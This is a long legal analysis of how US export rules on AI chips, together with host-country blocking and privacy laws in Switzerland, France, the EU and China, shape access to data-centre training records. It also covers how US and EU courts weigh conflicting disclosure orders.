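A supplier that sends chips without a licence needs to show that it had no knowledge of a restricted use. Under the export regulations, knowledge includes awareness of a high probability, so a supplier cannot protect itself by asking no questions. A note to section 744.24 tells suppliers to get enough information about the data centre's customer checks and be able to provide it. Suppliers should also keep records of those checks.

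The checks must cover whether persons in a restricted country directly or indirectly own or control any of the customers. BIS says this is to stop companies from avoiding the rule through restructurings and spin-offs. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) reads the note as requiring suppliers to consider control as well as ownership. The Singaporean developer's registration papers would therefore not be enough if a Chinese group appointed the developer's directors or owned it through a holding company in a third country.

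The data centre may also need to know whom its customers work for. According to the rule's preamble, a licence is necessary if the supplier has reason to know that an unrestricted customer is training models for a restricted company, taking part in such training, or providing models to one. If the developer were entirely Singaporean but trained a model under contract for a company in Shenzhen, the computing would count as provided "for" the Chinese company. The words "providing SI models" could, read literally, even cover a developer that sells Chinese firms subscriptions to a finished model. ("SI", for "super intelligence", is the Trump administration's term for AI.)

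Power logs and chip invoices would not reveal a contract like this, so the data centre has to ask the customer. The law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer expects companies to amend their rental contracts to get the information. A customer could lie, but its signed statement would then be useful evidence, which investigators could compare with the developer's bank records or correspondence with the Chinese client.

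The strictest part of the note covers data centres that decline or are "unable" to provide enough information to verify compliance. The supplier must treat this as a red flag, and the rule then presumes that the supplier knows of a restricted use unless it resolves the doubt before the sale. Ordinarily, the regulator would have to prove what the supplier knew.

A supplier must also tell a buyer that changing to a restricted use later requires authorisation from BIS. A data centre that takes on a Chinese customer two years after buying its chips will therefore find it hard to claim that it did not know about the requirement.

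These duties create several kinds of records:

| Record | Who creates it | How BIS would probably get it |
|---|---|---|
| Checks on who owns and controls each customer | Data centre, which shares enough with its supplier | From the supplier |
| Whom the customer trains models for | Customer, in its contract or a signed statement | From the supplier, or with a licence application |
| Computing capacity available to restricted companies | Data centre | With a licence application |
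| Use for recommendation systems only | Exporter | In the report that claims the exemption |

US export regulations generally require companies to keep records of a transaction for five years and to give them to BIS on request. A January 2026 BIS rule let Chinese buyers receive certain chips under licence if they screened their own customers to prevent unauthorised remote access (Federal Register, 2026).

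The most useful of these records for the investigators in the hospital case would be the name of the developer's real owner. The rule does not require anyone to record how long a training run lasted, how many operations it used or what data the developer trained on. If a data centre knows who its customers are and none of them are restricted, it also has no reason to measure what each one does with the chips.

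### How the rule avoids the Stored Communications Act

Salgado and Litt objected to the 2024 reporting proposal on the basis of the Stored Communications Act. Their objection may not apply to the new rule, because the data centre sends the information to a chip supplier, not to the government. The Act generally allows providers to give non-content customer records to private companies. The supplier can then pass the records to BIS because it is not the customer's cloud provider.

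A customer could argue that the supplier is only a messenger for the government. This argument would be strongest if BIS regularly collected whole customer lists from suppliers, whereas a supplier handing over its file on a single sale during an investigation would look much more like ordinary export compliance. The argument does not apply to a foreign data centre that the Act does not cover, but the privacy law of the data centre's own country may restrict what it can send to the supplier.

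### Monthly reports on five countries

The rule also requires a licence to send advanced chips to anyone in Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, where BIS sees a high risk that buyers will divert them. Buyers with a US headquarters or a US ultimate parent are exempt if the supplier reports to BIS under the new section 743.10.

The supplier must send each report by the first business day of the following month. Each report must give the parties and their ultimate parents, the final destination, any additional end users, the product, its total processing performance (TPP), the quantity and the date. BIS will gradually build a list of new chips, and their owners, in American-owned data centres in these countries.

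If the Seattle provider had put its 32,500 H100s in Malaysia after the rule took effect, the supplier's reports would show about 515 million TPP, and BIS could use that figure to calculate the cluster's maximum number of operations without asking the provider. The reports would not show which customer used the chips, and they would not cover the same purchase for Switzerland, which is not on the rule's country list.

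### If local law forbids the answer

Swiss law might forbid a data centre to give customer details to a foreign company. If a US court ordered the disclosure, the data centre could ask the judge to excuse it on that ground, and the judge could punish it for contempt if it still refused. The chip export rule requires no court order. If the supplier asks for the information and the data centre answers that Swiss law prevents it from replying, the supplier must treat that answer as a red flag. Unless the supplier can resolve the doubt, it must apply for a licence or find another buyer.

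Swiss law would protect the customer's details, but the data centre could lose its next delivery of chips as a result. The word "unable" in the rule suggests that the presumption applies even when the data centre has a good legal excuse. BIS could consider Swiss law when deciding on a licence, but would have no obvious duty to do so.

The data centre might reduce the conflict by withholding customers' names. The rule requires sufficient information about the customer checks, which may not always include names. The data centre could describe its procedures and certify that no restricted company owns or controls any customer, or have an independent auditor confirm this. But BIS might not accept certificates without names, because a supplier cannot verify ownership checks without knowing who the customers are. The data centre could also write consent to disclosure into its contracts, if Swiss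 law lets customers waive their protection.

BIS also threatens countries that "tolerate evasion" with import restrictions, new licence requirements for chips or a lower status in the US export control system. A general secrecy law is not evasion in itself, but BIS could accuse a country of tolerating evasion if its law regularly prevented suppliers from checking for Chinese customers.

This power is strongest over a data centre that plans to expand. One that has all the chips it needs, or can buy enough from Chinese manufacturers, has less to lose by staying silent. It may still face penalties, but BIS would first have to find evidence from another source that the data centre is serving restricted companies.

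### Does BIS have the authority?

The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 gives BIS authority over exports, reexports and transfers of items. WilmerHale questions whether this covers renting out computing power, especially by companies outside the United States. BIS had supported a bill, the Remote Access Security Act, that would expand its authority to cover remote access. The House passed the bill in January 2026 and a Senate version has sponsors from both parties, but it has not become law (Crowell & Moring, *House Passes Remote Access Security Act*, 2026). A data centre could argue that BIS would not have needed the bill if it already had this authority.

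BIS has a good case for new shipments, because a licence for a physical chip has long depended on what the buyer will do with it, and renting it to a Chinese company is one possible use. Its case is less convincing for chips already in place. BIS can call a new Chinese customer a change of use, and therefore a transfer, but a data centre that has served the same Chinese customer since 2024 has not changed how it uses its chips. WilmerHale note that the rule does not identify which prohibition a licence would lift for these existing arrangements. Under earlier guidance, as summarised in Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *BIS Clarifies Export Licensing Requirement for Advanced Computing Items*, bona fide data centre operators also did not have to stop using chips they already had.

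BIS now maintains that the words "for an entity" in the October 2023 rule have always covered chips sent to a data centre where a restricted company uses more than half of the computing power. It says that companies that broke the rule on this reading "should submit a voluntary self disclosure". Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) calls BIS's statements about past deployments significant but contestable. A company could cite the 2009 and 2014 advice in its defence, though that advice concerned the service of providing computing power and did not address why the chips were shipped.

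The rule would be difficult to challenge in court, because the 2018 Act exempts export control decisions from most of the usual procedures for contesting agency rules. A company might have to break the rule and then contest its validity as a defence. Even if a court rejected the parts that cover existing customers, the customer checks for new sales would probably survive, because they are conditions on a shipment.

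BIS also does not define "significant volume" for the February deadline, although A&O Shearman think it reasonable to assume that it means more than 12 million TPP. BIS is accepting comments until 19 January 2027, which leaves it 29 days to clarify the rule before the deadline. BIS (2026) states that the Treasury and the National Security Council wrote and directed the rule, and WilmerHale see this as a sign that government departments disagreed about issuing it.

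### Inspections and the host state's consent

Besides reviewing paperwork, BIS sends officers from US embassies to visit foreign buyers and check that goods are where the licence says they should be. These officers have no power to enter a building in another country, for the reasons given in the *Lotus* case, so they need the company's cooperation and the host government's permission.

BIS can restrict exports to a company when the host government blocks an inspection, even if the company was willing to be inspected. Under a policy it announced in October 2022, BIS begins adding the company to its Unverified List if the government has prevented a check for 60 days. Suppliers to a listed company face extra paperwork and cannot use licence exceptions. After another 60 days without a check, BIS begins adding the company to the Entity List. In December 2022, it moved nine Russian companies from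 the Unverified List to the Entity List because it could not carry out checks in Russia.

An alternative is to get a data centre's consent to inspection in advance. In 2024 BIS created a scheme that approved foreign data centres after a review by several US agencies. The scheme extended an older programme whose members had to agree to on-site reviews by US officials. The November rule abolished the data centre scheme, but BIS could still require the same consent as a condition of an individual licence.

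An inspection is a good way to find out whether chips are missing, because an officer can count the servers and compare their serial numbers with the supplier's records. To learn who rents the servers, the officer would need the data centre's customer files, which local law may protect even if the government has agreed to the visit.

### Malaysia and Singapore

Malaysia's trade ministry announced in July 2025 that anyone exporting high-performance American AI chips, or moving them through the country, needs a permit. Companies must also notify the authorities at least 30 days in advance if they know or reasonably suspect that an item not on Malaysia's control list will be misused.

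This gives Malaysia records of chips that leave the country, and US officials could request those records from its government. It doesn't cover remote access, because a data centre in Johor that rents its chips to a Chinese company exports no hardware. The November rule covers that case, but the information goes to American suppliers and BIS, and the Malaysian authorities may never see it.

Singapore's government has said it has no obligation to enforce other countries' unilateral export controls, but expects companies to consider any that apply to their business. In February 2025 its prosecutors charged three men with fraud for allegedly misleading server suppliers about who would receive the equipment. A customer that lies to a Singaporean data centre about having a Chinese owner might face a similar charge. Singapore could then gather evidence under its own criminal law, and the data centre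 would not have to choose between protecting its customer's privacy and keeping its chip supply.

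## Host-country laws that forbid disclosure

A data centre that receives a foreign court order, or questions about its customers from a chip supplier, must also obey the law of the country where it operates. Some countries have blocking laws, which forbid companies to give information to foreign authorities except through approved channels, usually mutual legal assistance. In other countries, privacy or data laws have much the same effect.

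Switzerland, where the developer in the main example rented its chips, relies on its Criminal Code. Article 271 punishes anyone who performs an official act on Swiss soil for a foreign state without permission, and Swiss courts count gathering evidence for foreign proceedings as such an act. In 2021 the Federal Supreme Court upheld the conviction of the chairman of an asset management firm who had given client files to the US Department of Justice. Article 273 punishes anyone who gives a business secret to a foreign authority. Both offences carry up to three years in prison, or more in serious cases.

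An employee in Zurich who copied the developer's invoices for the Canadian police would risk prosecution, even if a Canadian judge had ordered the company to produce them. Article 273 is less certain to apply, because a Singaporean company's secrets may have too little connection to Switzerland.

The table covers the main laws elsewhere. None of them mentions training records, so the second column is an inference from their wording.

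| Law | Training records it most clearly covers | Permitted channel | Maximum penalty for a company |
|---|---|---|---|
| French law of 1968 | Nearly all, if they are to serve as evidence abroad | Treaty request | €90,000 |
| GDPR, Article 48 | Names, IP addresses and other personal data | Treaty, or another ground for transfer in the GDPR | €20 million or 4% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher |
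| EU Data Act, Article 32 | Chip, power and billing data held in the EU | Treaty, or a foreign order that meets three conditions | Set by each member state |
| Chinese Data Security Law, Article 36 | Any data stored in mainland China | Approval by the Chinese authorities | 5 million yuan and possible loss of licence |
| US Stored Communications Act | Code, training data, saved models | US warrant after a treaty request, or an agreement with the United States | Damages to the customer |

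### The French law of 1968

If the developer had rented chips near Paris, Article 1 bis of the French law would probably cover all its training records. The article forbids anyone to request, seek or disclose economic, commercial, industrial, financial or technical information as evidence for foreign court or administrative proceedings, unless a treaty or other law allows it. Invoices count as commercial information and power logs as technical information. The ban applies even if the disclosure would harm no one.

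Rouhette, Barda and Aramouni, three lawyers who want foreign courts to take the French law more seriously, point out that because it also bans requests, a Canadian police officer who emails the Paris data centre to ask for the logs breaks it too.

Article 1 covers less information but applies even without foreign proceedings. It bars French citizens and residents, and the managers, agents and employees of any company with an establishment in France, from giving a foreign public authority information that could harm France's sovereignty, security, essential economic interests or public order.

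The non-binding *Guide à usage des entreprises d'identification des données sensibles* (2022), by the French employers' associations Afep and Medef and the government's economic security agency, SISSE, sets two conditions for identifying information as sensitive. Disclosure must threaten the company with very serious, long-term damage that could also affect the state, and the company or its activity must be strategic. The guide's examples of potentially sensitive data include algorithms, software, "paramètres" (settings, though the word could also describe a model's weights) and customer lists.

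A French developer's saved models could well meet both conditions. France screens foreign investment in AI research, and working in a screened activity is one sign that a company is strategic. The Singaporean developer's models probably would not meet both conditions, because France has little stake in them, though Article 1 bis would still apply to them.

France reformed the procedure in 2022 because foreign courts doubted that it enforced the law. A company that receives a foreign request must now refer it to SISSE, which gives an opinion within a month. According to SISSE's leaflet *Comment réagir à une demande étrangère d'informations ?*, this duty extends to French subsidiaries of foreign companies, so the Seattle provider's Paris subsidiary would have to comply. The opinion comes with an English translation that the company can show to the foreign authority. SISSE usually redirects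 the request to a treaty channel, but it can decide that some sensitive documents should not leave France at all.

SISSE has applied the law to a cloud provider's records. Canadian police wanted subscriber details and metadata for four IP addresses from OVHcloud, a French company. heise online's *Canadian Court* reports that SISSE sent two letters, in May 2024 and January 2025, warning that direct disclosure would be illegal. The French justice ministry promised to speed up a treaty request, which would take a matter of weeks, according to OVHcloud (2026). SISSE's position suggests that the law covers even the most basic training record, the customer's identity. An Ontario judge ordered the disclosure anyway, for reasons the next section explains.

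The fines are small for a large company. Renting 32,500 H100s for 90 days would cost about $140 million at $2 per chip-hour, so a €90,000 fine would be less than 0.1% of one customer's bill. The threat to employees is more serious, since individuals face up to six months in prison. According to Theatrum Belli's *Proposition de loi de sécurisation de l'économie française*, a bill submitted to the National Assembly on 3 March 2026 would raise the maximum to €5 million or 10% of turnover for companies, and to €1 million and five years in prison for individuals. The bill would also punish companies that fail to consult SISSE, which currently carries no penalty, according to Rouhette and colleagues. The bill does not appear to have passed.

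It is less clear how the French law applies to requests made under the US export rules on chips. A supplier that asks a French data centre about its customers is a private company, and there may be no foreign proceeding. But the guide warns that foreign authorities also make requests through third parties, such as auditors acting for them. A cautious data centre would ask SISSE and could wait a month for an answer. Meanwhile, the supplier would have to treat the missing information as a red flag under the US rule.

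### Personal data and Article 48 of the GDPR

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) applies to personal data, meaning information about identifiable people. Under Article 48, a foreign court judgment or agency decision ordering a company to hand over such data is enforceable only if it is based on an international agreement, such as a mutual legal assistance treaty. This rule does not affect the GDPR's other grounds for sending data abroad.

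The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the national privacy regulators, finalised guidelines on Article 48 of the GDPR in 2025. Under their two-step test, the company needs a legal basis for disclosing the data and then a separate ground for sending it outside the EU. Biometric Update's *US defense of CLOUD Act puts digital ID procurement in focus* summarises the main point, that a foreign demand is not sufficient legal ground by itself. Without a treaty, the company would have to rely on narrow exceptions, such as transfers for important reasons of public interest that EU or national law recognises.

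The Board also considered cases where a foreign parent company receives a demand and asks its European subsidiary for the data. Article 48 does not cover that internal request, but the subsidiary still needs a legal basis and a ground for transfer under the GDPR.

For most training records, the GDPR is a modest obstacle. It does not protect information about companies, so the developer's business name, invoices and chip-hours are generally outside it. Personal data includes the names, work email addresses and IP addresses of the developer's engineers, as well as a cardholder's details. A provider could often delete these and send the rest, which would be enough to calculate the maximum number of operations the training could have used but might not identify who controlled the account.

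The developer's files are harder to separate because text collected from the internet contains information about enormous numbers of people, and nobody could remove it all before handing over a training dataset. The Board has also declined to treat every model trained on personal data as anonymous, so saved versions of a model could count as personal data if someone could extract information about individuals from them.

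### A foreign demand for chip-hour logs under the EU Data Act

The European Union's *Data Act* (2023), which has applied since September 2025, covers much of the data that the GDPR does not. Article 32 requires cloud providers to take technical, organisational and legal measures to prevent foreign governments from getting non-personal data held in the EU where this would conflict with EU or national law.

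Suppose the developer's chips are in Frankfurt, and a Canadian judge orders the Seattle provider and its German subsidiary to produce hourly logs of the chips in use. The provider would first check whether Article 32 of the EU Data Act applies. The logs contain no personal data once the provider removes usernames, and Article 32 covers any non-personal data that a cloud provider holds in the EU, including logs it created itself. Renting out servers and networks is a data processing service under the Act if customers draw on a shared and flexible pool of computing. It is less clear whether a cluster built for a single developer qualifies. The Act exempts custom-built services from some of its rules on switching between providers but not from Article 32, which suggests that lawmakers did not mean to exclude them entirely.

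The provider would then look for an international agreement, because a foreign order is enforceable in the EU only if it is "based on" a treaty with the EU or a member state. Canada has a mutual legal assistance treaty with Germany, but the judge's order did not go through it, so German courts would not enforce the order.

The Act's wording leaves unclear whether the provider may comply of its own accord to avoid a penalty in Canada. Paragraph 3 allows some disclosures "in the absence of an international agreement", and Canada and Germany have one. On a strict reading, the Canadian police must therefore use the treaty, but on a looser one, paragraph 3 applies whenever no agreement covers the particular order.

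If paragraph 3 applies, the provider would check whether handing over the logs might break another EU or national law. In France, the 1968 law would create such a conflict. Germany has no general blocking law, so the most likely conflict is with trade secret protection, because detailed hourly logs could reveal trade secrets.

Under the text, the provider must take further steps only if there is a risk of conflict. The German regulator, the Bundesnetzagentur, takes a stricter view. Its *International governmental access to data* tells providers that, without a treaty, they may share data only if this causes no conflict and the foreign legal system also meets certain standards.

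The Act sets three such standards:

1. The foreign system must require orders to give reasons, be proportionate and be specific, for instance by showing a sufficient link to certain suspects or offences.
2. A court must be able to review the provider's objections.
3. That court must have the power to take account of interests that EU or national law protects.

The Canadian order would probably pass. A judge issued it in a criminal investigation, and a company can ask the court to change or cancel an order for data that is "otherwise protected from disclosure by law", as privacylawyer.ca's *What digital sovereignty?* (2025) explains. A US grand jury subpoena normally gives no reasons, so it would have more difficulty meeting the first standard. A secret directive under section 702 would probably fail.

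A provider that is unsure may ask the national authority for an opinion, particularly if the logs contain trade secrets. It must ask if it thinks disclosure could affect national security or defence. The Bundesnetzagentur considers only opinions on national security or defence binding. If the authority does not reply within a month, or finds that the standards are not met, the provider may refuse the request. Many foreign orders allow much less than a month, so the provider would need an extension from the Canadian court and should preserve the logs in the meantime.

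Before complying, the provider must tell the developer about the request, unless the request is for law enforcement and secrecy is necessary to protect the investigation. The provider must hand over only the minimum that a reasonable reading of the request permits. If the police just want to estimate the size of the training run, daily totals of chip-hours might be enough.

Article 32 covers only data held in the EU, which leaves a large gap. If a provider bills all its customers from Seattle, the invoices are already in the United States, and a US or Canadian order can cover those copies. The Bundesnetzagentur notes that the rules do not restrict exchanges of data between companies, so a German subsidiary may be able to send chip-hour totals to its parent every month as ordinary business. The provider's general duty to prevent unlawful access might count against an arrangement designed to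 evade the rules, but probably not against routine accounting.

The Act also requires providers to state on their websites which country's jurisdiction covers their infrastructure, and to describe their safeguards. Its preamble recommends encryption, audits and certification. These measures work best for the developer's files, because a provider could still read its own power meters even if the customer held the encryption keys.

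Proposed amendments would leave these rules largely unchanged for cloud providers. The European Commission wants to extend Article 32 to other bodies, such as services that broker data between companies, according to the marked-up text from Osborne Clarke (2025). In March 2026 the European Council urged lawmakers to agree on all such pending packages by the end of the year, according to a Council of the EU document.

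### China

China has the broadest ban on disclosure. Article 36 of the 2021 Data Security Law forbids organisations and individuals in China to give data stored there to foreign courts or law-enforcement bodies without official approval. The law defines data as any record of information, so the ban covers technical, commercial and personal records, whether the cloud provider or the developer created them. The Personal Information Protection Law has a similar ban for personal data, with fines of up to 50 million yuan or 5% of annual turnover. A 2018 law on criminal cooperation forbids anyone in China to give evidence to foreign investigators without the government's consent.

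The Article 36 ban depends on where the data is stored. It doesn't cover a Chinese cloud company's power logs in Frankfurt if they never leave Germany, but it does cover copies in a billing system in Hangzhou. The Chinese term for law enforcement also includes administrative regulators, so a foreign AI regulator would probably need approval as well. The law sets no deadline for granting approval.

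Some of a developer's files could also need an export licence. Since 2020, China has restricted exports of personalised recommendation technology and certain AI interface technologies. A foreign investigator who wanted source code for these technologies might need Chinese officials to approve both the disclosure and the export.

In April 2026 the State Council, China's cabinet, added rules against foreign laws that apply to conduct outside the countries that made them. According to Xinhua's *China issues rules on countermeasures against foreign states' unlawful extraterritorial jurisdiction* (2026), the rules cover foreign measures that violate international law and harm China's sovereignty, security or development interests, or the rights of its citizens and organisations. Chinese officials decide which measures qualify.

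White & Case's *China issues new countering improper extraterritorial jurisdiction regulations* explains that China's justice ministry can forbid people and companies to comply with a foreign measure that China considers improperly extraterritorial, and can approve exceptions case by case. The government can freeze the Chinese assets of foreign companies that help enforce the measure, or restrict their trade and data exports from China. Affected Chinese companies can sue for damages. China's commerce ministry has issued a first blocking order against US sanctions, according to Reed Smith's *China issues regulations on countering foreign improper extraterritorial jurisdiction*.

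The rules name no specific foreign laws, but the US restrictions on renting chips to Chinese companies are an obvious candidate. If the ministry issued an order against those restrictions, a Chinese customer might be unable to disclose its ownership to a Swiss data centre. If the data centre then cancelled the rental, it could face a lawsuit in China. That threat would matter mainly to providers with offices or customers in China.

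### The US bar on giving content to foreign governments

The US Stored Communications Act, which limits American investigators, also blocks foreign ones. It bars providers that serve the public from disclosing the content of customers' files unless an exception applies, and a foreign court order is not an exception. The main exceptions for a foreign government are the customer's consent and a special agreement with the United States, such as Britain's.

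Canadian police who want the developer's code from the Seattle provider therefore have to use the treaty. Geist (2026), a Canadian law professor, describes the steps. The police send their request to Canada's justice department, which forwards it to its US counterpart. US officials then get an order from a US court and serve it on the provider. For code, the order would be a warrant based on probable cause.

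As worded, the Act's emergency exception does not cover foreign police. Providers may disclose content to a "governmental entity" if someone's life is in danger, but the Act defines this as a US federal, state or local body. If the attacks on the hospitals were still going on, the Canadians would probably have to ask the US authorities to get the files and pass them on.

The same definition helps the Canadian police obtain non-content data. The Act restricts voluntary disclosure of customer records only when the recipient is a governmental entity, and the Canadian police do not meet that definition. The Seattle provider may therefore give them the invoices and chip-hours without any US legal process, although it could not volunteer the same records to the FBI. These are the records that best show the size of a training run.

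Where US law allows disclosure, a US provider may comply with a foreign order, but US law does not require it to. Geist argues that a Canadian production order has no force abroad and that Google is not legally required to obey one. Some Canadian courts disagree. The dispute often has little practical effect, because most large US technology companies voluntarily follow Canadian orders where US law allows, according to privacylawyer.ca, a blog by a lawyer who advises companies on police demands.

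American permission would not override Swiss law. If the logs exist only in the Swiss data centre, the provider's staff there would still have to consider the Swiss Criminal Code. If the Seattle office already has a copy, the company could hand that over without involving anyone in Switzerland.

### Keeping foreign-controlled providers out

Some governments prefer to avoid conflicts between American orders and their own laws by choosing providers that no American court can easily command.

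France's national cybersecurity agency certifies cloud providers under a security standard called SecNumCloud. LeMagIT's *Données hébergées en Europe* explains that certified providers must be legally independent of non-European countries because storing data in Europe does not protect it if a company subject to foreign law controls it. Their headquarters must be in the EU, and non-EU shareholders may hold at most 24% individually and 39% together. Government policy steers public bodies with particularly sensitive data towards certified providers, but private developers can choose any provider.

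Supporters of these rules got their best-known evidence in June 2025, when Anton Carniaux, the director of public and legal affairs at Microsoft France, testified under oath to a French Senate inquiry into public procurement. Asked whether he could guarantee that Microsoft would never pass French citizens' data to the US authorities without France's approval, he said that he could not, but that it had never happened. His answer made the conflict clear to people who had relied on the data being in Europe, though it revealed nothing new about the CLOUD Act, which had been in force for seven years.

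Other governments have reached similar conclusions about particular contracts. Biometric Update reports that in October 2026 the Netherlands confirmed its ban on the American company Kyndryl buying Solvinity, a Dutch cloud company that supports the national login system. Swiss Justice Minister Beat Jans reportedly blocked a plan to use Amazon's cloud for part of the country's electronic identity system.

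The EU's proposed Cloud and AI Development Act would turn this approach into a common system for public authorities. It would create four levels of assurance. The first covers processing and storing data in Europe, the second safeguards against foreign influence, the third European ownership and control, and the fourth greater control over software suppliers. Each authority would choose a level based on its own risk assessment. The EU could recognise some providers from outside the bloc, so the proposal would not completely ban American companies.

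These rules would affect training records mainly when a public body pays for the training. If a French ministry trained a model with a certified provider, the provider would have no American parent to receive a US order. The provider could still come under US jurisdiction through its own American business, and a supplier of American chips would still have to ask it about its customers. European ownership therefore protects the records much better from court orders than from suppliers' requests for information.

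### The American reply

The US government treats many of these rules as trade barriers. Geist compares the government's 2025 and 2026 reports on foreign trade barriers country by country. The 2025 report did not contain the term "sovereign cloud". The 2026 report covered more than 30 countries and had about half again as many references to cloud rules and data localisation (requirements to keep data in a country) as the 2025 report.

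The report objects to SecNumCloud's ownership rule and the Data Act's restrictions on sending non-personal data abroad. It also criticises a Canadian proposal to buy government cloud services only from providers that keep the data in Canada and are not subject to foreign laws allowing access without Canada's consent. China's rules are stricter than any of these because foreign companies established there can provide cloud services only through a Chinese partner.

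Geist's main criticism is that the report never mentions the CLOUD Act, although many of the measures respond to it. Geist also objects that the report does not distinguish security concerns from protectionism, so Canada's proposal appears alongside Turkey's ban on public bodies using the cloud.

On 23 November 2026, Secretary of State Marco Rubio sent US diplomats a cable telling them to counter foreign objections to the CLOUD Act. Biometric Update, citing Reuters, reports that Rubio singled out SecNumCloud and the proposed EU act, arguing that they effectively exclude American companies from sensitive projects. The diplomats have until 19 December to raise the matter with their host governments. The European Commission replied that its proposal balances Europe's technological sovereignty with openness to like-minded partners.

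The complaint is strongest against SecNumCloud, whose ownership limit excludes Canadian and Japanese companies as well as American ones, regardless of what access their home governments have to their data. A rule that excluded only providers that foreign law could compel to disclose data would be easier to defend, though American providers would still be excluded, as Microsoft's testimony shows. The complaint is weaker against Article 32 of the Data Act, which binds European and American providers alike and allows disclosure through treaties. The US ban on giving content to foreign governments is stricter than Article 32 in one respect, because it has no general exception for foreign orders that meet set standards.

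American pressure can work on smaller countries. El Salvador decided to allow credit histories in the cloud after talks with US negotiators, and the trade report presents this as a success. Geist expects the United States to try the same approach elsewhere. The EU is a much larger market and can refuse more easily.

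## How courts decide when the two laws conflict

If the Seattle provider tells a US judge that Swiss law forbids it to hand over the cluster's logs, the judge can excuse the provider, order it to comply anyway, or tell the prosecutors to request the logs from Switzerland through the treaty. Judges decide based on comity, the respect a court gives to another state's laws and interests. Comity gives them wide discretion, which American, European and Canadian courts have used differently.

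### The five factors in Aérospatiale

The leading American case began with a plane crash in Iowa in 1980. The injured people sued the two French state-owned companies that built the aircraft and asked them for documents. The companies replied that the request had to go through the Hague Evidence Convention, a treaty on gathering evidence abroad in civil cases, and that the French blocking law prohibited any other method.

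In *Société Nationale Industrielle Aérospatiale v. U.S. District Court* (1987), the Supreme Court held that the Convention was optional. It also held that a foreign blocking law does not take away a US court's power to order a company under its jurisdiction to produce evidence. Four of the nine justices would have made courts try the Convention first in most cases. The majority told judges to look at the facts of each case, and listed five factors:

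1. How important the records are to the case. A judge has little reason to make a company break foreign law for documents that merely confirm what others show.
2. How specific the request is. An order for one customer's invoices over three months fares better than an order for everything about that customer.
3. Whether the records originated in the United States. A company that creates and keeps them abroad has more reason to expect foreign law to govern them.
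4. Whether there is another way to get them.
5. The interests of both states, meaning the harm to the United States if the company refuses and the harm to the host state if it complies.

Many courts also consider how much complying would harm the company and whether it has acted in good faith. In *Société Internationale v. Rogers* (1958), the Supreme Court held that a judge could not dismiss a Swiss company's lawsuit for failing to produce bank records when Swiss law prevented it from doing so. The company had tried hard to get the records, and the Court regarded fear of prosecution as a weighty excuse.

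The Court gave the factors no fixed weights, so two judges can reach opposite results on the same facts. In *Richmark v. Timber Falling Consultants* (1992), for example, a Chinese state company cited China's state secrecy law when it refused to list its assets for an American firm it owed money. The federal appeals court for the western states accepted that the information was all in China and that the company might face prosecution there. It still upheld a fine of $10,000 a day, partly because the company could have avoided the conflict by paying its debt. A cloud provider could not do the same, because it is not a party to the dispute.

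These were civil cases, but judges apply similar reasoning to grand jury subpoenas, often with less sympathy for the company. In the 1980s a federal court in Florida fined the Bank of Nova Scotia $25,000 a day, totaling $1.825 million, for its delay in producing records from its Caribbean branches in a drug investigation.

### Three Chinese banks

In 2019 the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., considered subpoenas for bank records held in China. Prosecutors suspected a Hong Kong company of moving more than $100 million for a North Korean state bank in breach of US sanctions, and they wanted its account records from three Chinese banks that were not suspects. Two of the banks had US branches and received grand jury subpoenas. The third had no US branch, only correspondent accounts, which foreign banks hold at American banks to move dollars. It received a subpoena from the Attorney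 General under the Patriot Act of 2001.

The banks argued that Chinese banking law forbade them to give customer records directly to foreign investigators. China's Ministry of Justice supported them and asked the United States to seek the records through the two countries' mutual legal assistance agreement. The trial judge ordered the banks to comply, then fined each $50,000 a day when they refused, with the fines on hold during the appeal.

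The appeals court upheld the orders and the fines. It accepted the trial judge's finding that a treaty request would probably be futile, given China's poor record of answering earlier US requests for bank records. It also agreed that the US interest in cutting off money for North Korea's weapons programme outweighed China's interest in bank secrecy.

The two banks with US branches had agreed to US jurisdiction when they applied to open them. The court considered the third bank's dealings with the whole country, not just with Washington. It found those dealings sufficient for jurisdiction because the bank had chosen to keep accounts in the United States and the investigation concerned money that passed through them.

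A foreign cloud provider with no US office could face the same argument if, for example, it ran its customer accounts from servers in Virginia. But no statute gives the government the power over foreign cloud providers that the Patriot Act gives it over foreign banks with US accounts. The Act also lets the government make American banks close the accounts of a foreign bank that ignores a subpoena. The most similar threat to a foreign data centre is losing its chip supply under the November 2026 export rule.

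A provider with records in China could now cite a clearer prohibition than the banks did, because China enacted Article 36 of the Data Security Law, with its fixed maximum fines, in 2021. The provider would still face the finding that the treaty does not work. China could weaken that finding by quickly answering a few American requests under the treaty.

### The CLOUD Act's motion to quash

The CLOUD Act gave providers a separate way to object, a motion to quash (cancel) or modify the order, but few can use it for training records. The provider must reasonably believe that the customer is not a US person and does not live in the United States, and that disclosure would create a material risk of breaking the law of a "qualifying foreign government". A government qualifies only if it has a CLOUD Act agreement in force with the United States and its own law gives providers a similar chance to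 object. The United Kingdom and Australia have agreements, but Switzerland and China do not. *The EU's E-Evidence Legal Framework* (Salgado, Propp and Giacometti, 2026) reports that the EU was still negotiating one in June 2026.

The provider has 14 days to file the motion. It must preserve the files, but normally doesn't have to hand them over until the judge decides. The judge can grant the motion only if disclosure would in fact break the foreign law, the customer is foreign, and the interests of justice favour it. On the last point, the judge must consider:

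- the interests of both governments
- the likely penalties for the provider and its employees
- the customer's location, nationality and ties to the United States
- the provider's ties to the United States
- the importance of the information to the investigation
- the chance of getting it in time by a less harmful route

The motion covers only content. If the Singaporean developer had trained its model in Manchester, the provider could use the motion to protect saved models and code, but not invoices or records of chip-hours. The provider's right to object also depends on who the customer is. If the developer had signed up through a shell company in Delaware, the customer would be a US company and the motion would fail. *Legal Access to the Global Cloud* predicted that this part of the CLOUD Act would encourage providers to document their customers' nationality and location, as banks do.

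Congress left the ordinary comity test in place for orders that the CLOUD Act's motion to quash does not cover. A provider with logs in Zurich or saved models in Paris can therefore still cite *Aérospatiale*. How much weight a court would give that argument against a warrant is less certain, because a judge has already found probable cause.

### The EU's review procedure

The e-Evidence Regulation has its own test for conflicts with the laws of non-EU countries. Suppose German prosecutors order the Seattle provider's EU representative to produce the storage account records of the Swiss training run. Under Article 17, the provider has ten days to send a reasoned objection, which must explain the Swiss prohibition and why it applies. The provider may not object merely because the data is in Switzerland, or because Swiss law has no similar order.

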